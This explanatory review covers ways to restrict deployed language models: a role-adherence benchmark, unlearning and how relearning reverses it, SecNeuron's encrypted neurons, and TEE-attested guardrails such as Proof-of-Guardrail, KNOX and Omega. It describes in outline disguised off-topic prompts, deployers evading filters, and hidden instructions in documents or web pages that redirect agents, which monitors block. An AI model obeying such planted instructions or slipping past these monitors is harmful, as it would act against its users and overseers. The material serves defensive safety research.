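The largest Qwen model has an A of 99.1 and an R of 64.0, which gives a score of 77.8. The table shows English results for six of the models.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 79.3 |
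| Qwen3, 235 billion | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

Mistral has the highest overall score, but it refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered, which few restaurants would accept. The largest Qwen model answered nearly all legitimate customers and refused nearly all plain off-topic questions, so it would suit a company whose visitors are mostly honest. It still answered about 71% of the disguised questions. Larger models weren't always better at refusing these, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model refused more of them than the 235-billion-parameter one.

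Lei and colleagues improved the results by adding text that directed the model back to its assigned role or to the question itself. They report a gain of 41% for Llama 3.3 from directing it back to its role. The off-topic questions were harmless exam questions, so the test measures how well a model keeps to its role, not whether it would help with something dangerous. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

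A company that runs its own chatbot can restrict how people use it without relying on the prompt. It can add a filter that blocks anything unrelated to its business, limit the length of answers, or cap the number of requests from each visitor. A restaurant assistant that can write only 100 words at a time can still help customers order lunch, but it is poorly suited to programming.

### What narrowing achieves

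A small model is cheaper to run and may be too weak to help with the most serious kinds of harm. DistilGPT2 has 82 million parameters. Generating each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so it needs about a hundredth of the computing power of a model with 8 billion parameters. It also gives poor advice on difficult laboratory work. This protection doesn't depend on the runtime, because changing the software around a weak model doesn't add to what the model knows.

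The protection comes mainly from the model's limited ability, whatever task it was trained for. A small model can still be good enough for misuse that requires only fluent text.

Narrowing a model also does not reduce misuse within its permitted task. A coding model must be able to write code that handles network connections, passwords and file encryption, and malicious programs use the same techniques. Removing the model's ability to write stories or diagnose illnesses would not change that risk.

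A company can get more reliable protection by limiting what the software around the model can do. If a restaurant's chatbot can look up only the menu and the current customer's order, a visitor who gets it to ignore its instructions still can't use it to read other customers' records.

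## Encrypting parts of a model to limit its tasks: SecNeuron

A restaurant can restrict its chatbot through the surrounding software because it runs that software. A developer that licenses a model for a hospital's own servers doesn't control the software there, so any limit on the tasks the hospital can use the model for has to be in the model file. The developer could prepare a separate model for each set of permissions. Wang and colleagues propose a more efficient system, SecNeuron, in which every customer downloads the same encrypted model and gets keys only for the parts that its permitted tasks use.

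### The cost of many versions

If a developer can allow or forbid each of five tasks, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 sets of permissions that allow at least one. Making a separate model for each set would take 31 models, or 2ᴺ − 1 for N lockable features (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025, *LOCKET*). The model in Wang and colleagues' timing tests takes up 6.4 GB, so 31 versions would need about 198 GB. With SecNeuron, customers download 6.4 GB once and then a 694-byte key whenever their permissions change.

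Storage alone is a weak argument for SecNeuron, because 198 GB fits on a laptop and a developer would prepare only the versions that customers ordered. Making the versions can cost far more than storing them. If the developer leaves abilities out by filtering the pretraining data, each set of permissions needs its own pretraining run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put the training cost of five versions at five times that of one, which they consider prohibitive for the largest models.

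Developers who run the model on their own service can use a cheaper method. He and colleagues keep one base model and, for each lockable feature, train a small add-on that makes the model refuse requests for it. When a customer connects, the service attaches the add-ons for every feature the customer hasn't bought. In their tests, the model refused all ordinary requests for locked features, at most 5% of adversarial prompts succeeded, and performance on unlocked features fell by no more than 7%. But the method assumes that customers never have the weights. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had the weights reactivated locked features by fine-tuning.

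### Unlearning as a way to limit tasks

A developer can also try to remove an ability from a finished model by unlearning, which means training the model further to make it worse at a chosen subject. Wang and colleagues object that unlearning, like task fine-tuning, is irreversible, so the developer would still need a separate version of the model for each set of permissions.

Unlearning has usually been too easy for attackers to reverse. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the remaining facts returned close to its original level. The retraining had not included those facts, so unlearning must have hidden most of them without removing them.

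Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same test on Llama-3.1-8B and looked for the reason. They found that unlearning mostly changes a few dominant directions in the model's activations, which vary most from one text to another. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive how much of the change in direction k an attacker reverses after T training steps:

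share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, and c is a constant. If c × σₖ² × T is 3 for a dominant direction, the attacker reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore developed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which directs the changes towards the minor directions.

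The table shows their results on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where guessing would score about 25%. MLP Breaking and CIR are newer unlearning techniques than RMU, and the researchers combined both with MCU.

| Method | Cyber score after unlearning | Cyber score after retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | not tested | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
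| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last combination resisted this attack well, and the model lost almost no general knowledge. Unlearning may therefore be a better safeguard than commonly believed, although an attacker with more data or a different method might do better. Unlearning still doesn't solve the problem of separate versions.

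### How SecNeuron works

SecNeuron leaves the model's training alone and locks some of its neurons. To choose them, the developer runs the model on examples of each task and records how active each neuron is. I(t, n) is the average activity of neuron n on task t. The neuron's score for that task is:

S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × (highest I(t′, n) on any other task t′)

The penalty, scaled by λ, lowers the scores of neurons that also matter for other tasks. Suppose λ = 0.5. A neuron with an activity of 0.8 on code and 0.7 on maths scores 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 for code. Another neuron, with 0.6 on code and at most 0.1 on any other task, scores 0.55. SecNeuron selects the second neuron first, although it is less active on code, because locking it should do less damage to other tasks. For each task, SecNeuron selects neurons from the highest score down until they account for a set share of the total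 score.

Some neurons will be on more than one task's list, so the software sorts neurons into groups that don't overlap. With only code and health, the four groups would be neurons on the code list only, the health list only, both lists and neither list. Five tasks give up to 32 groups. The number of combinations still grows quickly, but each one needs only a short key instead of a whole model.

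The developer encrypts each group's weights with a separate key, using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a fast and widely used method. It then encrypts these keys with ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption, which controls who can use them. The developer attaches a rule to each encrypted key, such as "institution = hospital AND licence = true". Each customer receives a personal key that encodes its attributes, and decryption works only if those attributes satisfy the rule. Decryption doesn't require permission from a server each time, but the developer has to check that the customer is a licensed hospital before issuing the personal key.

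The rule for a group of shared neurons joins the tasks with OR, so a customer with permission for either code or health can unlock the neurons that both tasks use. Locking them would harm the task the customer has paid for. Any customer with at least one permitted task can also unlock the neurons that no task selected.

The customer's software can unlock the model using an index of about 513 KB that lists the key for each neuron, or without an index by trying each of the customer's keys on every neuron. It can recognise a wrong key because the decrypted numbers don't look like trained weights. In common floating-point formats, for instance, some are implausibly large. Wang and colleagues report that this check never made a mistake. The software then deletes the neurons that stayed locked, which saves some memory. When one task is forbidden, this removes about 12% of the neurons in the model's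 feed-forward layers.

Wang and colleagues timed the process on OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, using five tasks:

| Step | Computing time | Data sent at first | Data sent when permissions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer encrypts the model | 137 seconds, once | 6.4 GB + 8.9 KB | 694 bytes |
| Customer unlocks it, with index | 45 seconds each time | 6.4 GB + 522 KB | 694 bytes |
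| Customer unlocks it, without index | 167 seconds each time | 6.4 GB + 8.9 KB | 694 bytes |
| Encrypting and sending the whole model again | 136 seconds each time | 6.4 GB | 6.4 GB |

When permissions change, the developer can make a new key in 0.006 seconds, but the customer still waits one to three minutes. A hospital would hardly notice the delay, though a family switching a device to child mode might.

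### How many tasks one model can separate

SecNeuron can lock a task only if the task depends on enough neurons that the others can do without. Wang and colleagues derive a limit, the Task Capacity Upper Bound:

Σ |Cₜ| ≤ |M|

|M| is the number of neurons in the model. |Cₜ| is the size of the smallest set of neurons whose removal pushes performance on task t below a threshold chosen by the developer. The proof is a counting argument. To be separately lockable, each task needs a set of neurons that overlaps with no other task's set, and together these sets can't contain more neurons than the model has. Since Cₜ is the smallest set that works, it can't be larger than the set reserved for that task.

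Wang and colleagues found a suitable set of about 15% of the neurons for each task. If no smaller sets would do, a developer could separate at most six tasks in a model, because seven would need 105% of the neurons. Even two tasks can't be separated if they need the same neurons, because the developer can't lock one without locking the other. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend against separating very similar tasks, such as writing Python and writing Java.

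The smallest set of neurons is also hard to find in practice. Wang and colleagues suggest removing neurons in order of importance until performance falls far enough. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, so a developer whose estimates add up to more than 100% can't be sure that separation is impossible.

### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested six language models from the OPT, Galactica and Gemma 2 families, with between 6.7 and 30 billion parameters. They mainly measured the percentage of tokens that a model predicted correctly in text from each field. They report that accuracy on permitted tasks stayed within 2% of the original, while accuracy on forbidden tasks fell below 25%. For a customer with no keys, accuracy was 0% on every task.

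These headline figures don't hold throughout the paper's five-task test. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-27b, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Locked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99% | 63.03% | 81.99% | 86.35% | 60.08% |
| Health | 28.45% (locked) | 63.23% | 80.89% | 86.51% | 60.51% |
| Health and code | 27.76% (locked) | 59.95% | 50.75% (locked) | 84.95% | 59.41% |
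| Health and maths | 27.00% (locked) | 60.56% | 78.20% | 47.03% (locked) | 59.25% |
| Health, email and code | 21.64% (locked) | 29.44% (locked) | 36.73% (locked) | 82.69% | 55.95% |

Only one of the eight locked scores is below 25%. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues use a looser standard, which a drop in accuracy of more than 40% also meets. The code score of 50.75% fails both standards because it is only 38% below the original. Five of the twelve permitted scores fell by more than two percentage points, including stories, which fell by 4.1.

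The code score fell further, to 36.73%, when email was locked as well. The rule for shared neurons is a likely reason, because a customer with permission for email can unlock any neurons that email and code share. The other tasks a customer has bought can therefore affect how much of a forbidden ability remains. Wang and colleagues used one selection threshold for every task and suggest setting a higher one for sensitive tasks such as code. That would lock more neurons but might also damage the permitted tasks more.

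Token accuracy is a rough guide to whether a model can still write a program. The unlocked Gemma model predicts 82% of code tokens and writes working code, partly because a program can be correct without matching the original token for token. Below a certain accuracy, mistakes probably accumulate until the code is useless, and Wang and colleagues argue that this happens even when accuracy is still above 35%. Their evidence is an example in which Gemma-2-27b was given a prompt that could be used to create ransomware. The unlocked model wrote suitable code, while the locked one produced nothing meaningful but could still do maths. They don't report how often locked models wrote programs that ran, which would be a better test.

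On a public collection of malicious code, token accuracy fell from 59% to 15%. This is the strongest safety result, since 15% is well below the table's scores for ordinary code. The lock reduces the model's ability to write any code, including the hospital clerk's spreadsheet macro.

Locking a task also made it harder to extract the training data associated with it. When OPT-6.7B was limited to stories, an attack that recovers personal details from a collection of emails succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from about 30%. A test of whether particular research papers had been in the training data did no better than chance.

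### Whether a deployer could train the ability back

All these scores are for the model as SecNeuron leaves it. Wang and colleagues don't report any attempt to retrain a locked ability, although their threat model gives the deployer full access to the model's files. A hospital with permission for health tasks has a working language model with some neurons missing. It could try to restore the model's coding ability without breaking the encryption, by adding neurons or training the existing ones on freely available code.

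In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took small language models trained to find names in text, disabled the half of each model's neurons most closely associated with place names, and retrained the models. For DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, disabling the neurons cut the F1 score from 93.7 to 3.4, and two passes through the training data restored it to 91.5. Other neurons took over the task, especially ones that had already responded to similar ideas. However, finding names is much simpler than programming, and Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the same data that had taught them the task.

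Results from larger models support the idea that a task can depend on a small share of the neurons. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that Alibaba had specialised for maths or code. Removing the 10% of feed-forward neurons most specific to maths or code destroyed performance on that task, while question answering and conversation remained fairly stable. Siam and colleagues did not test whether maths and code could be separated, because earlier research suggests that the two share underlying structures.

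They also found that fine-tuning repairs much of the damage from pruning, but they tested this only after removing the neurons least relevant to the task. With 35% of those gone, the larger coding model solved 43% of programming problems, down from 85%, and fine-tuning on 7,000 examples raised that to 68%. Someone attacking SecNeuron would start without the most relevant neurons, so recovery could be much harder.

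*PrivDNN* (2026), which describes another way to encrypt part of a neural network, does include a test in which the attacker replaces the encrypted weights with new ones and retrains the network. In most cases the recovered networks performed noticeably worse than the originals. That is encouraging for SecNeuron, but the test assumes that the attacker has few training examples, and a deployer trying to restore a common skill such as coding would have plenty.

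SecNeuron probably resists retraining better than refusal training does, because the deployer lacks some of the weights, so changing how the model responds isn't enough. It may resist less well than filtering the pretraining data, because the unlocked neurons were trained while the model was learning code and may have kept some of that knowledge. Settling this would require a test that compares the cost of retraining a locked model with the cost of training one that had never seen code.

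### What the encryption protects

Wang and colleagues prove that SecNeuron's encryption is as secure as the two methods it combines. An attacker who can't break either method learns nothing useful from the encrypted weights. The proof also covers customers who combine their keys, as long as the tasks are properly separable. For example, a customer with permission for health and another with permission for stories can't combine their keys to unlock the neurons reserved for code.

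These guarantees concern the secrecy of the locked weights, and don't establish that the remaining neurons can't perform or learn the task. The proof about combined keys assumes that locking a task's reserved neurons makes the task unusable. Whether Gemma's code score of 50.75% counts as unusable depends on the threshold the developer has chosen.

The paper is also inconsistent about the length of the AES keys. Its algorithms generate a 64-bit key, but according to its security discussion, an attacker would have to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Standard AES has no 64-bit version, so the 64-bit figure may be a slip. It would matter if someone followed the algorithms and built the system with only 64 unpredictable bits in each key. An attacker trying a trillion keys per second could go through all 2⁶⁴ in about seven months, whereas 2¹²⁸ would take about 10 billion billion years.

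A more practical weakness is that customers can share what they unlock. Once a customer has unlocked its part of the model, the decrypted weights are on its own disk, and it can copy them to anyone. The 0% score for people without keys therefore holds only until one customer leaks an unlocked copy. Customers can also pool their permissions. If one has bought access to health tasks and another to code tasks, together they can use both, and a group that holds every permission between them can recover the original model. Wang and colleagues place such pooling outside their threat model, which covers only tasks that nobody in the group is permitted to use.

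The same problem makes permissions hard to withdraw. A new key can add a task in minutes, but a hospital whose coding licence expires may still have the old key and the unlocked weights. Switching a household device to child mode works only if the child can't access the adult version.

Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the keys and unlocked weights in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner should be unable to read. *LoREnc* (2026), a later encryption method for models on customers' devices, assumes that such hardware protects the keys. The hardware could make sharing and withdrawal much easier to control in SecNeuron, but the developer would then rely on it as well as on the encryption.

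### Building the separation in during training

SecNeuron has to find the neurons for each task after training has mixed them together. Roland and colleagues avoid this by keeping subjects apart from the beginning. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. A layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

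output = core(input) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

Each mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and learns from all of them, while the core learns from only some. The other modules are off and learn nothing. During general training, the software sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

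Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and on special material in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a subject's module left the model about as weak in that subject as one never trained on it. The result held after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, which was enough to largely reverse the effects of an unlearning method. A single training run produced all the versions, and customers could combine modules freely. In a separate series of models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the separation improved with size.

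A developer could leave the modules out of a downloadable model and send them to approved customers later. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has about 49 million parameters, or roughly 100 MB at 16 bits per weight. That is far more than SecNeuron's 694 bytes but much less than a whole model. Customers could still share the modules.

GRAM's main drawback is that the developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining, whereas SecNeuron works on a finished model. Roland and colleagues also haven't tested whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions. Their fine-tuning attack used less than a five-hundredth of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, and they expect a larger one to recover some of the ability.

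*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach closer to SecNeuron, called Tiered Language Models. Anyone can download and use the complete model. A secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of its weights, which gives the model extra abilities. The developer trains the public and rearranged versions together, which adds about 5% to pretraining compute if the rearranged version is trained only at every twentieth step. In tests on models with up to 650 million parameters, the rearranged version learned Spanish or how to follow instructions, and the public version did not.

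El Feghali and colleagues did test retraining. They taught the keyed version of a smaller model 400 invented biographies, then fine-tuned the public version on half of them. The public version learned that half but recovered none of the rest, even after 100 passes through the data. Someone with part of the key also recovered almost nothing until they had more than 90% of it. However, the method has no cryptographic proof of security, and the private training leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

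The biography test shows that the method can hide facts an attacker can't find elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the method can restrict general skills. All the models in the test learned the biographies they were shown at about the same speed, and an attacker who wants a public model to write Spanish can train it on Spanish text without the key. The same would apply to programming. An authorised customer could also give the key away, as with SecNeuron. The key would take up only about 266 KB, even for a model with 100 billion parameters.

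## Proving that a filter ran: attested guardrails

A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers can promise to filter every request, but the developer and the patients can't see whether it does. Remote attestation could provide evidence. The hospital would run the filter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), protected hardware where staff couldn't secretly change the code, and anyone could check a signed statement about which code is running. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of hardware for SecNeuron's keys.

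### How attestation works

Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how to prove that a public program produced a particular answer:

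1. The TEE loads the program, which contains the filter, and records a hash of its code, m.
2. The program receives a request x, produces an answer r, and calculates a second hash, d = Hash(x, r).
3. The TEE puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that only the platform holds.
4. The user checks the signature against the platform's published certificate. The user also hashes the program's public code and compares the result with m, then hashes the request and answer and compares the result with d.

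If everything matches, that program produced that answer inside a genuine TEE. The user still has to trust the platform's hardware and its handling of the signing key.

The filter's code also has to be public, and someone has to read it, because a hash doesn't show what the code does. The second hash ties the proof to a single exchange. Jin and colleagues allow a simpler version that hashes only the answer, which is weaker because a deployer could show the user an approved answer to a different question.

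### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans tasks and uses other software. The deployer may claim to run a filter but skip it or set it up badly. To prevent this, a public wrapper program contains the filter and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The deployer loads its own agent into the TEE after the platform has hashed the wrapper, so the agent's system prompts stay secret.

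The researchers tested this by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Nitro Enclave, which is Amazon's TEE for cloud customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the answers. The filters included Llama Guard 3 and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. They also ran the agent as a Telegram chatbot, and anyone talking to it could ask for a proof.

They then tried to cheat by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. The user's check caught every change. These trials show that the software works as designed, but such changes are much easier to detect than an attack on the TEE itself.

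The enclave made everything slower:

| Step | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing an answer, chat test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing an answer, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | not needed | 0.10 s | |
| User's check of the document | not needed | 0.005 s | |

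Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%, which matches the average of the two chat-test rows, but the average across all four rows is 30%. These percentages are approximate because the times varied a lot from one answer to the next. The delay comes from extra encryption and from passing network traffic in and out of the enclave. Someone chatting with the agent would wait about a second longer for a filtered answer with a proof.

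The price difference is larger. The machine with the enclave costs $0.192 an hour, or about $138 over 30 days, while a small machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 over 30 days. The enclave requires a bigger machine because it has to keep the whole filtering program and its own copy of Linux in memory. The extra cost would be smaller for a company that already rents a machine of that size. Neither price includes fees for the models, which ran elsewhere.

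Running the models elsewhere also weakens the proof. The enclave sent text for Llama Guard 3 to OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models. The proof covers the code that sent the text and acted on the reply, but not the model that produced the reply. The wrapper can confirm it has reached the real OpenRouter, but the user has to decide whether to trust the company. The user also has to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and keep the signing key safe. Trusting AWS is reasonable if the worry is a dishonest deployer, and AWS already hosts the agent.

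### A valid proof from a bad filter

When a hospital publishes such proofs, attestation supports the claim that its filter ran. It doesn't support the claims that the filter is good or that nobody at the hospital uses the model without it, though the hospital might want people to believe those too.

Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe texts in Jin and colleagues' test, and any harmful answer it missed could still come with a valid proof that the filter ran. A malicious deployer can also download the public filter and test it privately to find wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that evades its filter, misleads users with false advice, and shows them a genuine proof.

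Another risk is that the secret part of the agent, if it can run commands inside the enclave, might bypass the filter without changing the code that the platform measured. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret part to text prompts, with no executable code. That would make the proof more reliable, but it would exclude deployers whose agents depend on their own private software.

The Proof-of-Guardrail paper warns against advertising the method as proof of safety. It recommends that users demand proofs for filters that specialists consider best practice, because most users won't judge a filter's code themselves. This would help with poor filters, though a determined deployer could still search for weaknesses in a good one.

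### KNOX: checking the model and its actions

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts the models themselves inside protected hardware. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, where regulators observe an AI system in a controlled setting before its release. The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox. A regulator needs trustworthy evidence of how the system behaved, while the developer wants to keep its weights secret.

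KNOX uses two kinds of TEE: Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor (GPU). It hashes each model's weights and includes the hash in a signed record of the model's answers. If a deployer trained away a model's refusals, the hash would no longer match the approved model's. Proof-of-Guardrail lacks this check because it doesn't measure the deployer's secret agent.

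Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and email it to an auditor. A planning model receives only this request and lists the permitted actions in order, with details such as the auditor's address. A second model carries out the plan and reads the report, which might contain hidden instructions to send it elsewhere. A monitor checks each action against the list before it runs and blocks any that differ. The operating system separately limits which files and network connections the agent can use, and the monitor can stop a task that takes too long.

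A third model checks whether sending personal data complies with European data protection law or HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent sends a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, different rules would apply and the model's result might differ.

KNOX records every action, whether allowed or blocked, in a chain of hashes:

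cᵢ = Hash(cᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of entry i, and cᵢ₋₁ is the chain's value after the previous entry. If someone deletes the third of five entries, the chain's values for the fourth and fifth entries also change. The hardware therefore needs to sign only a summary of the finished record, and several regulators can check it independently.

### How KNOX performed

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 simulated cases covering 40 applications, such as Gmail and Slack. The tools returned placeholder results, and three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters carried out the plans.

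The monitor blocked every attempt to use a tool outside the plan and allowed every planned use, which follows almost directly from its requirement of an exact match. It would also block an agent that had a good reason to change its plan, for example because a file had moved. Duddu and colleagues accept this limitation in a sandbox, where a regulator can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether a system is ready for release.

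Some unauthorised requests come from inside a tool, where the monitor can't detect them. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, and adding the operating system's limits prevented all of them. However, the signed statement doesn't directly show that those limits were switched on. Duddu and colleagues describe a way to add this evidence but haven't built it.

The privacy judge was less consistent. It blocked all the illegal disclosures attempted by two of the models but only 81.8% of those attempted by the third, Gemma-3-12B. It also wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of legal disclosures. The signed record proves which judge made each decision and what it decided, but not that the decision was right.

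KNOX's own checks added less than 1% to the running time, assuming the models already run in protected hardware and excluding the one-time hashing of the weights. The figure also appears to exclude the time the judge takes to answer. Duddu and colleagues measured 30 to 53 milliseconds for the privacy check, which is far too short for a model with 9 billion parameters to reason about a case.

The simulated attacker planted instructions in outside material, such as a web page. The tests therefore give good evidence that KNOX can contain a misled agent, but they don't measure how well it withstands a deployer who attacks the hardware or the monitor.

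### Rules that users can set

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a third design, Omega, which lets both the agent's provider and its user set rules. A rule can limit which tools an agent uses, what information it gives them and how often it uses them. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and hidden text tells the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A rule allowing one purchase stops the second. Omega checks the rules outside the agent, keeps a log that nobody can alter undetected, and returns the relevant part of the log with the answer.

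Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify Omega's attestation procedure. They proved that a user who accepts a report received an answer from a genuine copy of Omega, as long as the hardware's own attestation works.

The prototype was less secure than the design because it lacked the hardware barriers meant to separate agents from the software that enforces the rules. The researchers estimated from a separate measurement that the barriers would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

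### What protected GPUs cost

In Bodea and colleagues' tests, the H100's confidential mode slowed text generation by less than 3%. The wait for the first word rose from 23 to 31 milliseconds, an increase too small for a person to notice. The whole system was 7% slower than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than agents in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Duddu and colleagues cite other benchmarks in which running models in TEEs added less than 7% overhead.

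These slowdowns are small enough for many businesses. But Bodea and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with only one request per second. A large model spread across many busy GPUs could slow down more.

Attestation takes longer than the computation itself when a system starts. In Omega, checking the platform took 8.3 seconds and checking the model 15.6 seconds. The system can reuse those results, so each later request and answer adds only about 0.2 seconds.

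### Preventing unfiltered copies

A proof covers only the answer it comes with. A hospital could provide genuine proofs for its public chatbot while staff used an unfiltered copy of the same model on another machine.

To rule this out, a developer must keep usable weights inside protected hardware. It can send the customer encrypted weights and release the key only to a TEE whose attestation matches an approved program that includes the filter. If the customer removes the filter, the program's hash changes and the TEE doesn't receive the key.

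The security company OPAQUE has proposed a standard for writing down such conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the check happens before an agent's first request, and the system must also handle later software updates. The standard is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

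Attested guardrails can't prevent misuse of a model whose weights are already public. A deployer can run gpt-oss-120b in a TEE and prove that its filter ran, but anyone can download another copy and run it on an ordinary machine without the filter.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes controlling chips instead of copies of models. Chips would attest to the work they perform, and work without attestation would get only limited computing power. Gomes argues that this would be better than restricting open models, because restrictions could push users towards less visible services and make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without these controls would remain in use for years and that the proposal poses a risk to civil liberties. The limits would also do little about small models, which need only an ordinary graphics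 card.

### Closed models in a customer's building

Closed models are better suited to this approach because the developer has never published the weights. On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through a service called AWS AI Factories. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

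The customer provides the building, power and network connection, while AWS installs and operates the system. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that the available models include Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in a limited number of regions. The Turkish bank Akbank, which must follow local rules on where it keeps data, is an early customer.

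A model can therefore run in the customer's building without the customer controlling the runtime. The bank's data stays on site, but AWS still manages the software.

The service uses Amazon's Nitro v7 hardware, which is meant to keep AWS and Anthropic from seeing the customer's requests and answers. To prevent misuse, the system also has to keep the customer from copying Anthropic's weights. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports Amazon's claim that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises for the first time. This suggests the hardware protects the weights too, though it isn't proof.

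Google offered something similar earlier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Google was releasing Gemini for customers' data centres, with confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. According to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, the hardware protects the model's owner against unauthorised access and tampering, and also protects the customer's data. This is the manufacturer's claim, not an independent test result. Google's package also includes tools that help companies detect harmful content.

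Confidential computing can also make misuse harder to detect. The AI company Cohere now sells a hosted service designed so that Cohere can't read its customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't record or leak that data. Attestation can thus prove that a filter ran or that nobody kept a log, depending on the code. To detect harmful projects split across many requests, a developer would need the approved software to also look for patterns across requests and report them, as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to do.

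The customer's physical access to the machines is another weakness. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from KNOX's guarantees, and cite several that read secrets by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. One of them, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, the type of memory found in recent servers. An attacker who obtained the decrypted weights this way could run an unfiltered copy elsewhere, and one who obtained a signing key could also forge the attestation. Amazon can limit this risk in its own data centres by restricting who enters, but not in a building that a dishonest customer controls.

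### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's review of 20 controls on running models separates technology that companies already sell from protection that would withstand an adversary. At least one major provider uses the basic technology commercially for 15 of the controls, including access limits, output filters and rate limits, but a regulator may not be able to rely on it. For example, providers publish test results for their models but don't sign them in a way that outsiders can verify.

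Ansari estimates that TEE attestation is about two to three years from wide use. Cloud companies had the hardware, but according to documents from May 2026, none of the four providers in the study offered attested answers through its main model service. The later products from AWS and Cohere suggest that companies can add them quickly when customers want privacy. For certificates that tie each answer to particular weights, the estimate is five to ten years, although KNOX already produces something close to them in the laboratory.

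Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. It would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but Ansari reports that for the largest models it is still orders of magnitude too slow and expensive for commercial use.

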